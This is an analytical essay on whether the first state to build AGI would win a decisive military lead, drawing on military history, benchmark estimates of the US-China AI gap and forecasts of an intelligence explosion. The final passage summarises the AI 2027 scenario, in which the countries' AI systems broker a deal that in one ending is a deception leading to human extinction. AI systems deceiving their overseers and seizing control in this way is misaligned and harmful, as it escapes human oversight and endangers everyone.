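A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position if it waits. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought such wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage in power. They have doubts about an attack on a nuclear power but do not rule one out. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles near its coast. A state might take a similar risk to avoid permanent domination, especially if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

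Taiwan makes the danger worse. It produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the United States and China already disagree about its status. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. In such a war, either side might attack the other's AI industry, even if neither had gone to war for that reason.

Leaders' beliefs about AGI could matter more than its actual abilities. Mueller makes this point about deterrence in general, and Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the RAND collection, warns that a state that thought its deterrent was about to fail might feel an "imperative to strike first". Weisiger thinks preventive war is unlikely if leaders share his view of AGI's limits. This gives governments a practical reason not to exaggerate what AGI would do.

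The more convincing the claim that the first state to build AGI would win any war, the stronger a nuclear rival's reason to act while its weapons still work. If the rival acted then, the AGI state could not win without unacceptable losses. Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner for seeming to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war.

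Proponents could answer that an intelligence explosion might be over before a rival noticed or decided how to respond. That is possible if a cyber attack alone would be enough to overcome the rival's nuclear deterrent. Otherwise the leader would have to build and deploy large numbers of sensors, drones and interceptors after the explosion, while its rival watched and still had nuclear weapons.

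## What the history of military technology shows

Historians and political scientists mostly find that being first to invent a military technology matters less than how quickly and how well a state's forces learn to use it. The clearest exceptions are the colonial wars of the nineteenth century, in which European states had steamships and machine guns and most of their opponents could make neither.

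### The cost of adopting a new weapon

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how widely a military innovation spreads, and who gains from it, depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how hard it is for an armed force to adapt to it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. An innovation is cheaper to adopt if civilian companies have their own reasons to develop the technology. Adapting is hard if the innovation changes what an armed force sees as its main job, or threatens the status of the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

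Nuclear weapons were very expensive but did not force armed services to reorganise. Rich states could add them fairly easily but most poor states could not, which widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Aircraft carriers were both expensive and disruptive. Britain's navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at fighting with battleships and mainly wanted planes to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield with its own striking power. The Soviet Union later spent decades trying to master carrier warfare and failed.

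Most countries never tried to build aircraft carriers. They preferred to counter them with submarines and anti-ship missiles, which cost far less. So a rival does not always have to match an innovation, and a state without AGI might also look for a cheap way to defeat a state that had it.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) applies the theory to AI, which he compares to electricity or the combustion engine. If armed forces can adapt commercial AI, it should spread quickly and being first should bring little advantage. He expects something like the rivalry over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century, when several countries competed and none could shut the others out. But the most useful military AI might have no civilian equivalent. For example, rivals would struggle to copy software that coordinated a whole battle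 at machine speed, so the first state to have it would keep its advantage for longer. Very high computing costs would also help the leaders by pricing out most other countries.

The leading military may still use the technology badly. Horowitz cites the X-47B, an American drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself. The US Navy chose to buy a refuelling drone to support its piloted aircraft rather than an armed successor. He thinks leading militaries are especially prone to such choices because they keep believing they are ahead until the moment it matters.

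Horowitz's article is about narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and he mentions AGI only briefly. He thinks one country is unlikely to get far enough ahead to lock in its lead before others catch up. He does not argue the point in detail, and he was writing in 2018, when AI could do very little AI research. His account of why armed forces resist change is better supported than his forecast about AGI.

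Critics have also questioned how he measures organisational capacity. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, they object to his use of a terrorist group's age as a sign of its flexibility and suggest using its size instead. Their dispute is about suicide bombing, but the difficulty is general. Unless someone can measure a military's ability to adapt before it tries, the theory will explain past successes better than it predicts future ones.

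### Battleships and tanks

Britain completed the battleship HMS Dreadnought in December 1906. It had ten heavy guns, while earlier battleships usually had four, and steam turbines made it faster than any of them. It made every older battleship second-rate, and Britain had more of those than any other country.

Germany commissioned its first ship of the new type in October 1909, less than three years later. Horowitz argues that the change helped newer naval powers such as Germany gain on Britain after a period of inferiority, because they had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon. But Britain might also have lost ground by waiting, since the United States and Japan were already planning similar ships.

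Britain stayed ahead by building more dreadnoughts than Germany. When the fleets met at Jutland in 1916, Britain had 28 dreadnought battleships and Germany had 16. Germany sank more ships than it lost, but its fleet returned to port and the British blockade continued. Britain's advantage came much more from its shipyards and budget than from having built the first dreadnought.

A state with AGI could face the same problem as Britain in 1906, when HMS Dreadnought made Britain's own older battleships obsolete. Horowitz thinks swarms of cheap, networked weapons could make expensive ships and aircraft vulnerable. The United States has more of these ships and aircraft than any other country, so it would have the most to lose if AGI made them obsolete, even if an American lab had built the AGI.

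Britain was also the first country to use tanks in battle, on the Somme in September 1916. France followed in April 1917. Germany built only about 20 tanks of its own design during the war, and the 1919 peace treaty banned it from having any. Yet when Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940, its tanks reached the English Channel in ten days, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

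Britain and France together had more tanks than Germany, and many of the French ones had thicker armour and better guns. Horowitz notes that both sides also had trucks, radios and aircraft. He attributes Germany's edge to blitzkrieg, a way of combining these technologies to overwhelm an advanced opponent. Germany concentrated its tanks in ten armoured divisions, with radios to coordinate them, while France spread many of its tanks among the infantry. The German plan was also a gamble, as Weisiger points out, so the speed of the victory partly reflects Allied mistakes and German luck.

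Germany also lost its lead in using tanks after about three years. Its opponents learned to fight in a similar way, and in July 1943 the Soviet army stopped a major German tank offensive at Kursk.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest precedent for one state having sole possession of a revolutionary weapon is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from the first US test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Japan surrendered within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the Soviet Union had also just declared war on it, and historians disagree about which mattered more. The monopoly may then have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but nobody can show that Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

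The United States' monopoly on atomic bombs did not give it control over its main rival. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, with Soviet support. That June, Stalin blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, and the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though these planes could not carry atomic bombs. The Western powers defeated the blockade by supplying the city from the air. Communists also won the civil war in China.

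In mid-1948 no other country had atomic bombs, but the United States had only about 50, and preparing them for use would have taken days. It could have done terrible damage to Soviet cities, but the Soviet army might still have overrun Western Europe. American leaders also decided against a preventive war. People who believe the first state to build AGI would win any war can therefore argue that the American monopoly was too weak, and American leaders too cautious, to show what a decisive advantage would do. An AGI state with better weapons and fewer scruples might gain much more from its lead.

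The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years, although the bomb should have been among the hardest technologies to copy. It was a secret government project that needed rare materials and huge factories. Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its own version in 1949. Less than two months before that test, the CIA had estimated that it would most likely happen in the middle of 1953. The United States therefore misjudged its lead by about four years, even though the large factories a bomb programme requires should have made the Soviet effort easier to detect.

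Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, doubts that nuclear weapons are the right comparison. She classes AGI with information technologies such as the internet, which have military effects only when someone connects them to hardware. Strategists also compared some of those earlier technologies to nuclear weapons, and scholars later judged the comparisons misleading. Her argument suggests that AGI would take longer to affect the military balance than a bomb that existing aircraft could drop. It applies less well to cyber attacks, which use hardware the victim already has.

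### Technologies that spread through a whole economy

If AI is more like electricity than a weapon, the history of electricity should be a better guide than the history of the battleship. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) examines general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in many industries, and work best when other technologies adapt to them. Factories, for example, gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came only after they reorganised production so that each machine had its own motor.

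Ding and Dafoe find that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change armed forces broadly and slowly. The key electrical inventions date from the 1870s and 1880s, but militaries took many decades to spread electricity through their branches, using it for radio, searchlights, submarine propulsion and aiming guns. Electricity also raised industrial productivity, which increased the number of weapons a country could make.

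They argue that countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology gain the most from it, which they call the industrial dependency hypothesis. The Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in battle in 1904. But Russia produced little electricity, and its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Without enough engineers, factories and power stations, Russia could not take full advantage of electrification, and being first with one important military use did it little good.

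This contradicts Horowitz's expectation that commercial technology spreads quickly and narrows the gap between countries. Ding and Dafoe think a rival could obtain the technology and still lack the industry to use it widely. That would help a leading state with a strong economy, so their theory supports part of the case for a lasting advantage. But the advantage would build up gradually, whereas most proponents expect a sudden one.

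Ding extended the argument to whole economies in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that Germany made the famous breakthroughs in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, while the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes through many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely through the American economy. He thinks the United States is now better placed than China to spread AI because more of its workers have the necessary engineering skills.

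*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a roundtable review of the book. David Kang thinks Japan fell short mainly because its population was much smaller than America's, in which case the spread of computers explains less than Ding believes. Ding replies that Japan was a serious challenger, whose economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s. Daniel Drezner raises a more serious problem for using the theory to make predictions. He says it works only in retrospect, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose.

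Factories first used electricity as a direct replacement for an older technology, and Pruet and colleagues suggest that people may still be using AI in the same way. If so, a state could have AGI for years before its armed forces changed enough to exploit it.

### Why the Gulf War was so one-sided

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate what a technological lead can do, but experts disagree about how much technology contributed to the result. The Dupuy Institute's *Technology And The Human Factor In War* (2018) distinguishes "technocrats", who credit stealth aircraft, guided missiles and superior electronics, from "humanists", who credit better training and skill.

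In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the military analyst Stephen Biddle argues that both camps are wrong about why the US-led coalition lost so few people in the 1991 Gulf War. About 240 of its 795,000 troops died in the fighting, or fewer than one in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in its invasions of Poland and France. The most accurate forecast published before the war was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

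Air power alone does not explain the result. Around 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived six weeks of bombing, and Biddle estimates that at least 600 of them fought back. The quality of the American tanks does not explain it either. The US Marines mostly used tanks from the 1960s and lost fewer tanks than the US Army, which had the latest model. At the army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with the latest tanks almost always lost to a well-practised opponent that simulated the Soviet-designed tanks Iraq used.

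Poor Iraqi skill cannot be the whole explanation either, because earlier armies had fought just as badly without suffering such a lopsided defeat. Biddle thinks advanced technology made Iraq's mistakes far more damaging than they would once have been. His main example is the Battle of 73 Easting on 26 February 1991. Three American cavalry troops destroyed a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard, including 113 armoured vehicles, and lost one vehicle to Iraqi fire.

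The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles didn't stop American shells, and they were the only features in a flat desert, so the Americans could see where to shoot. Iraq's forward observers also failed to warn the main force. Many tank crews were probably out of their vehicles, and some seem to have mistaken the ground attack for another air raid and taken shelter.

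To test his explanation, Biddle used a detailed computer simulation of the battle that let researchers change one condition at a time. The attackers had thermal sights that could detect tanks through a sandstorm, and their control of the air had led Iraqi crews to stay out of their tanks.

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning and exposed tanks, as in the real battle | 2 |
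| Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Exposed tanks | About 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Control of the air | No warning and exposed tanks | 16 |
| Control of the air | Exposed tanks | 39 |
| Neither | No warning and exposed tanks | 40 |

When the simulated Iraqis made neither mistake, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles despite their better technology. American skill mattered too. In another run, the Americans had all their advantages and the Iraqis made both mistakes, but the American formation was strung out, as a poorly trained unit's might be, and lost more than 25 vehicles.

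Biddle concludes that new technology acts as a "wedge" between skilled and unskilled armies, but has much less effect on the results of wars between equally skilled ones. According to *Transformation*, the Ashbrook Center's review of his later book *Military Power*, he makes the broader argument that success depends more on "force employment", or how an army uses what it has, than on technology or numbers. Weisiger similarly thinks that even an AGI that planned perfectly would find it hard to break through troops who disperse, hide and trade ground for time.

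The simulations cover one battle, and their results depend on the accuracy of the model. The condition without mistakes was also very demanding. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, explains that the simulated Iraqis then fought as well as Americans in every respect but kept their own equipment. Few armies could fight that well, and fixing just one mistake hardly helped the Iraqis.

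In the same commentary, Biddle answers critics who offered other explanations. Daryl Press thought either the coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough to win. He cited the battles at the Burqan oil field, where Marines with older equipment beat an Iraqi attack without loss, and at Wadi al-Batin, where he thought American tanks were almost invulnerable whatever the defenders did. Biddle replies that the Marines at Burqan were mainly defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions, and that the Iraqis at Wadi al-Batin shot badly and still destroyed four of the best American tanks. Thomas Keaney put more weight on air power, and Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts on the coalition's better knowledge of where everyone was.

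Biddle and Press were partly answering different questions. Press asked why the coalition won so easily, while Biddle asked why it lost fewer people than any comparable attacker. Biddle's question is more relevant to the claim about AGI, because a decisive advantage requires winning with losses the victor would accept.

Biddle's findings can support either side of the AGI debate. A rival with competent troops and ordinary AI might avoid most of the mistakes that ruined the Iraqis, and the AGI state's technology would then achieve much less. But AGI might supply skill as well as equipment. It could look for mistakes across an entire front and respond within seconds. Few armies fight without making mistakes, and Biddle's simulations suggest that a single kind of mistake can be enough to lose a battle.

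The victory also had political limits. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait and stopped, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

### Steamships, quinine and machine guns

Colonial conquest is the strongest historical evidence that a technological lead can be decisive. The standard work is Daniel Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* (1981). Pruet and colleagues mention it as one of several examples of how general-purpose technologies have changed the balance of power more often than particular weapons have. Another example is the marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude and exposed countries previously safe from European navies.

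Steamships let Europeans fight far up rivers where sailing ships struggled against the current. In the First Opium War, the Chinese fleet had nothing that could stop an iron steamer armed with heavy guns. In 1842, British steamers towed warships up the Yangtze and blocked the canal that carried grain to Beijing. China signed a peace treaty that August and gave up Hong Kong.

Quinine, a drug against malaria, had as much military importance as guns, because disease explained much of Europe's earlier failure to conquer the African interior. Of the 48 Europeans on a British trading expedition up the Niger in 1832, only nine survived. In 1854 the members of another expedition up the river took quinine every day, and none of them died.

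Machine guns and fast-firing rifles made battles extremely uneven. At Omdurman in Sudan, on 2 September 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army of about 25,000 faced a force roughly twice as large. The Anglo-Egyptian army killed more than 10,000 of its opponents in a morning and lost about 50 of its own men.

Horowitz notes that machine guns helped the attacker when only one army had them, but contributed to the stalemate of the First World War, when both sides had them and barbed wire. Britain's machine guns were better in 1916 than at Omdurman in 1898, but they could not give it a similarly one-sided victory over Germany, which had them too.

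The losers' inability to copy the weapons therefore mattered as much as the size of the gap. Samori Touré, who ruled a large state in West Africa, had blacksmiths who could copy French repeating rifles by hand, but they couldn't make enough, and the French captured him in 1898. His problem was the same one that Ding and Dafoe identify in Russia, on a much larger scale. European governments also tried to preserve the gap, agreeing in 1890 to restrict the sale of modern firearms across most of tropical Africa.

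States that could get modern weapons had a much better chance in war. Ethiopia bought rifles and artillery from several European countries, including Italy. In 1896 its much larger army destroyed an Italian army at Adwa, and it stayed independent for another four decades. Japan went further. After an American fleet forced its way into Tokyo Bay in 1853, Japan built a modern industry and navy, and in 1905 it defeated Russia, a European great power.

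The colonial powers had other advantages besides their technology. Most of the soldiers on the winning side at Omdurman were Egyptian or Sudanese, and European armies often relied on local allies who had their own reasons to fight. Their opponents also could not attack London or Paris, so a government could lose a colonial battle and send another army.

A state with AGI that attacked a country with no AI, little industry and no powerful ally would resemble the European empires. China and the United States are much more like Germany and Britain in 1906, because each can copy what the other builds. Proponents can answer that Japan needed half a century to catch up. If AGI compressed a century of military progress into a decade, even a capable rival might not have time to catch up.

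### Whether AGI breaks the pattern

We can't tell from these cases how often being first helps. There are only a few of them, and writers tend to choose famous ones. Ding and Dafoe mention a review that drew 60 military innovations from 73 books and articles, and electricity was not among them. Historians may also prefer surprising stories, such as that of the country that invented the tank and was nearly defeated by it, to stories in which the inventor won as expected. That would make the first states to have a technology look less successful than they usually were.

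The proponents' best reply is that no earlier technology could do research. Unlike the dreadnought or electricity, AGI could design its own successors and train engineers, so it might produce a stream of innovations and help its owner adopt each one. In the roundtable on Ding's book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a related question, whether AI is unique because it replaces workers and might spread by replicating itself. Pruet and colleagues write that governments lack the institutions and experience to cope with the pace of military science that AI might bring.

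This objection is especially serious for Ding's theory, which holds that new technologies spread slowly partly because a country has to train large numbers of people to use them. If a state could run millions of AI engineers, that delay might almost disappear. Older machines did speed up research to some extent, and one of the first calculations run on the American computer ENIAC, in 1945, was for the hydrogen bomb. But people still had to choose the problem, write the program and decide what to do with the answer.

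The reply works less well against Horowitz, because armed forces often fail to adapt even when somebody has told them how. Charles de Gaulle published a book in 1934 urging France to create a professional armoured force, and the French army largely ignored it. An AGI could write a better plan in minutes, but generals would still have to accept it, even if it meant giving up their own commands. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process". A state with AGI could avoid this problem by letting the machine make the decisions, but only if its leaders trusted it enough.

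If AGI is so unprecedented that the past is no guide, then the Gulf War and the colonial conquests are not evidence that the first state to build it would win any war. Proponents can avoid this contradiction by using history only to show that a very large technological gap produces easy victories, and arguing separately that AGI would create such a gap because it could do research. That argument is consistent, though none of those easy victories was over a nuclear power.

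## How long leads in AI last, and what forecasters expect

American companies have led in AI for years, and most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind. A gap of that size would matter far more if AI took over AI research and sped it up, and forecasters disagree about whether that will happen soon.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually take the follower's best model today and work out how long ago the leader had one as good. This requires a common scale. The research institute Epoch AI built one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a curve:

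expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits these values to all the results together, so a model doesn't need a score on every benchmark.

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier on this scale since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The top place in the index changed hands among American companies 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. One company's lead is therefore much shorter than the country's, and a government that relied on a single company would often not have the best model.

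Many newer figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, available only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, so the comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This method favors open models. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have a higher score outright, the average gap grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company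 Moonshot AI on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on the stricter test.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, have also made estimates, AISI's in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), analyses Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research, adds two newer figures.

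| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 against American models, on nine benchmarks | About 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models against closed ones, on cyber attacks | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 against American models, on an estimated ECI score | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open against closed models, on understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
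| Epoch AI, October 2026 | The Chinese model GLM-5.3 against closed models, on cyber skills | 6 to 7 |

AISI tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, in two ways. On a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, it did about as well as the best closed models from February. In a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the network result less weight because it comes from fewer tests. The simulated network also had no defenders fighting back, so neither test measures how the models would do against a well-protected army.

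AISI had measured a gap of six to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the followers gained ground. But CAISI concluded that the gap was widening. Using two benchmarks that developers could not have trained on, it found DeepSeek V4 closer in performance to GPT-5, released eight months earlier, than to the newer American models that DeepSeek had compared it with. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index by the company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap. The tests cover different skills and models, so they don't establish a trend in either direction.

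The choice of benchmark can greatly change the estimated gap. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 calculated that it was only about six weeks behind by that measure. He thinks the index gives too much weight to short coding tasks and to agents, which carry out tasks on their own. By mid-September, newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

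Still, a model that is months behind can be very useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025. But they think the newer models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic has made its money from.

### Looking forward instead of back

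All these figures measure how long ago the leader reached the capability its rival has now. A state planning a war would need to know how long its rival will take to reach the leader's current capability. The two gaps are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate, but the second is longer if the leader has just made a jump.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was such a jump. scaling01 estimated its ECI score at about 161, against about 155.5 for Kimi K3. He then extended the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies and found that both would reach 161 nearly nine months after Mythos Preview came out, although Kimi K3 was only about five months behind when he looked backwards. The trend for China's best models gave 11 months. These extrapolations rest on a handful of models and on his estimates of both scores, but they suggest that the usual figures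 understate the lead after a sudden advance.

### Secret and military systems

The measurements cover only systems that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Six weeks is more than a third of a four-month lead. Chinese companies presumably keep unreleased models too, so the American lead is not necessarily six weeks longer than measured.

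Military systems are even harder to compare. A state could train a model on classified data about submarine noise or radar, and its scores on public coding and mathematics tests would reveal little about how well it found submarines. AISI says its cyber results do not support conclusions about any other capability. A government could therefore be well ahead on public benchmarks but behind in a secret programme, or the reverse. The United States misjudged its lead over the Soviet atomic bomb programme by years, and today's public measurements might not prevent a similar mistake about a classified AI project.

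Impressions of who leads can change quickly, even in cyber operations, which outsiders can test. In May 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot had a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. But those benchmarks did not test hacking. When AISI and CAISI tested the ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to exploit 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, it did much worse than the leading American models, The Decoder reported. This result supports Amodei's claim that China was behind but does not confirm by how much, and CAISI attached a wide margin of error to it because it came from a single benchmark.

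### How rivals catch up

AI companies can learn from rivals' published research, but also from the products of rivals that publish little, because a product shows what is possible. Anson Ho gives two examples in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model of a kind that reasons at length before answering, several other companies released similar models within months, some using several times less computing power. But Ho notes that even a rival who understood an advance on the day of its release might need three months just to train a model that used it.

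When a developer releases a model's weights, others get the finished model. Nobody can recall it once other people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Open weights currently help third countries most. A state with no AI industry of its own can download a Chinese model and be only months behind the United States, provided it has the chips to run it.

A follower can also train its model on the answers of a better one, a method loosely called distillation. Ho reports that about four billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to other models, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. He guesses that distillation lets a company get close to the frontier with several times less computing power. But the student model loses ability as it gets smaller. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored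 71.5%, a student nearly as large scored 62.1%, and the smallest scored 33.8%. A student can also do well on popular benchmarks and worse on other work.

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted distillation activities", The Korea Times reported. Several of China's leading AI companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

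Researchers also carry knowledge with them when they change companies, and Ho mentions moves from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral. But researchers also move towards the leaders, who pay much more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for differences in prices, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

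Theft could close the gap much faster than any of these, because a thief who copied a model's weights would not have to train its own. But the thief would not get the leader's chips, and the stolen model would start to fall behind as soon as the leader trained a new one, unless the thief could use it to improve its own research.

### What keeps rivals behind

A shortage of chips is the biggest obstacle for Chinese AI companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company behind the GLM models, combined. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments rather than for training the final model, so a company with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. Ho thinks that distillation and copying narrow this disadvantage but cannot make up for a tenfold difference. American export controls help to maintain the difference by restricting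 sales of advanced chips to China.

Yet companies with far fewer chips have stayed within months of the frontier. A very large advantage in computing power has so far produced only a short lead. Ho does not expect the gap to narrow much for two or three years but is less sure after that, when China may be making better chips of its own.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* said in November 2026 that the US government had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and that Zhipu had reportedly delayed releases because it had fewer advanced chips. DeepSeek was moving to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. American developers were also hiding more of their models' reasoning to make distillation harder. The article estimated that the gap, then three to six months, could grow to as many as nine. This is a journalist's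 projection, but the reasons behind it are plausible.

A state that built AGI in secret might keep its lead longer than today's gaps suggest, because its rival could no longer learn from its products. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer divide China's AI capability into two parts. One comes from its own chips, data and researchers. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers and the help that American models give to Chinese engineers. They are interested in whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down, but their distinction also matters here because secrecy would reduce the second part.

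The current figures therefore measure a lead whose holder sells its best work, or something close to it, to the public. How much longer a secret lead would last depends on how much of China's progress comes from the United States, which nobody has measured well.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose that the first state to build AGI uses it to make AI research run k times as fast, and that its rival needs L months to reach the same point. During those months the rival continues at the ordinary pace. When it arrives, the leader will be ahead by:

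lead in ordinary progress = k × L months

A four-month lead equals eight months of ordinary progress if research runs twice as fast, and 40 months if it runs ten times as fast. The table also shows a less favourable case, in which only algorithmic progress speeds up. AI improves through both better algorithms and more computing power, and AGI could speed up work on algorithms long before it built more chip factories. If each source provides half of ordinary progress and algorithms improve k times as fast, the multiplier is (k + 1) / 2.

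| Speed of research (k) | Four-month lead if all progress speeds up | Four-month lead if only algorithms speed up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 40 months | 22 months |
| 50 | 200 months | 102 months |

Eight months is roughly the time between OpenAI's GPT-5, in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. Forty months is slightly more than the time from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. So at k = 2 the leader would have a better version of its rival's system, and at k = 10 it would have a system that might seem to belong to a different era.

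Once the rival has its own AGI, its research speeds up too. If both then improve at the same rate, the rival is still four months behind, but four months now brings more progress than it did before. The gap keeps growing only if the leader's research continues to accelerate.

A lead in AI need not produce a lead in weapons of the same length. Aschenbrenner imagines a century's military progress in less than a decade, more than ten times the normal pace. At exactly ten times, his lead of one to three years would amount to 10 to 30 years of military technology, close to his estimate of the coalition's lead in the Gulf War. But China's average lag in AI since 2023 is seven months, which would amount to less than six years of military technology at that pace. To turn seven months into 20 years, military research would have to run about 34 times as fast as normal. His comparison therefore requires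 either a longer lead than the average so far or much faster research.

The state also has to build and field whatever its AGI designs. If a rival starts building a comparable weapon only when its own AI is good enough to design one, the leader will have the weapon to itself for:

L + rival's building time − leader's building time

If both states need 24 months to build the weapon once they have AGI, a four-month lead in AGI makes the leader the only state with the weapon for four months. If the rival needs only 18 months, it will have the weapon two months before the leader. If AGI halves the leader's building time to 12 months and does nothing for the rival's, the leader is the only state with the weapon for 16 months. Industrial capacity can therefore matter more than the original lead. The rival can also start on countermeasures before its AI matches the leader's, so the formula probably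 overstates the leader's advantage.

Cyber attacks largely avoid this delay, but any time the leader spends making its AI safe still uses up part of the same few months. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she argues that the fear of losing a race makes any lead seem too small.

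### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

The value of a lead depends largely on k, and forecasts of k vary widely. The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, an American company uses each generation of AI to build the next. By September 2027 its systems have sped up algorithmic progress about 50-fold, limited by the computing power available for experiments. China steals one of the company's models, but its leading project is still about two months behind.

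By the simple formula, a two-month lead when algorithmic progress is 50 times faster than usual equals more than eight years of progress at the usual rate. Yet the United States does not defeat China in a war in either of the scenario's two endings. In both, the two countries' AI systems help arrange a deal, which in one ending is a trick that leads to human extinction. The forecasters most often associated with an intelligence explosion therefore did not treat a swift American military victory as the natural result.

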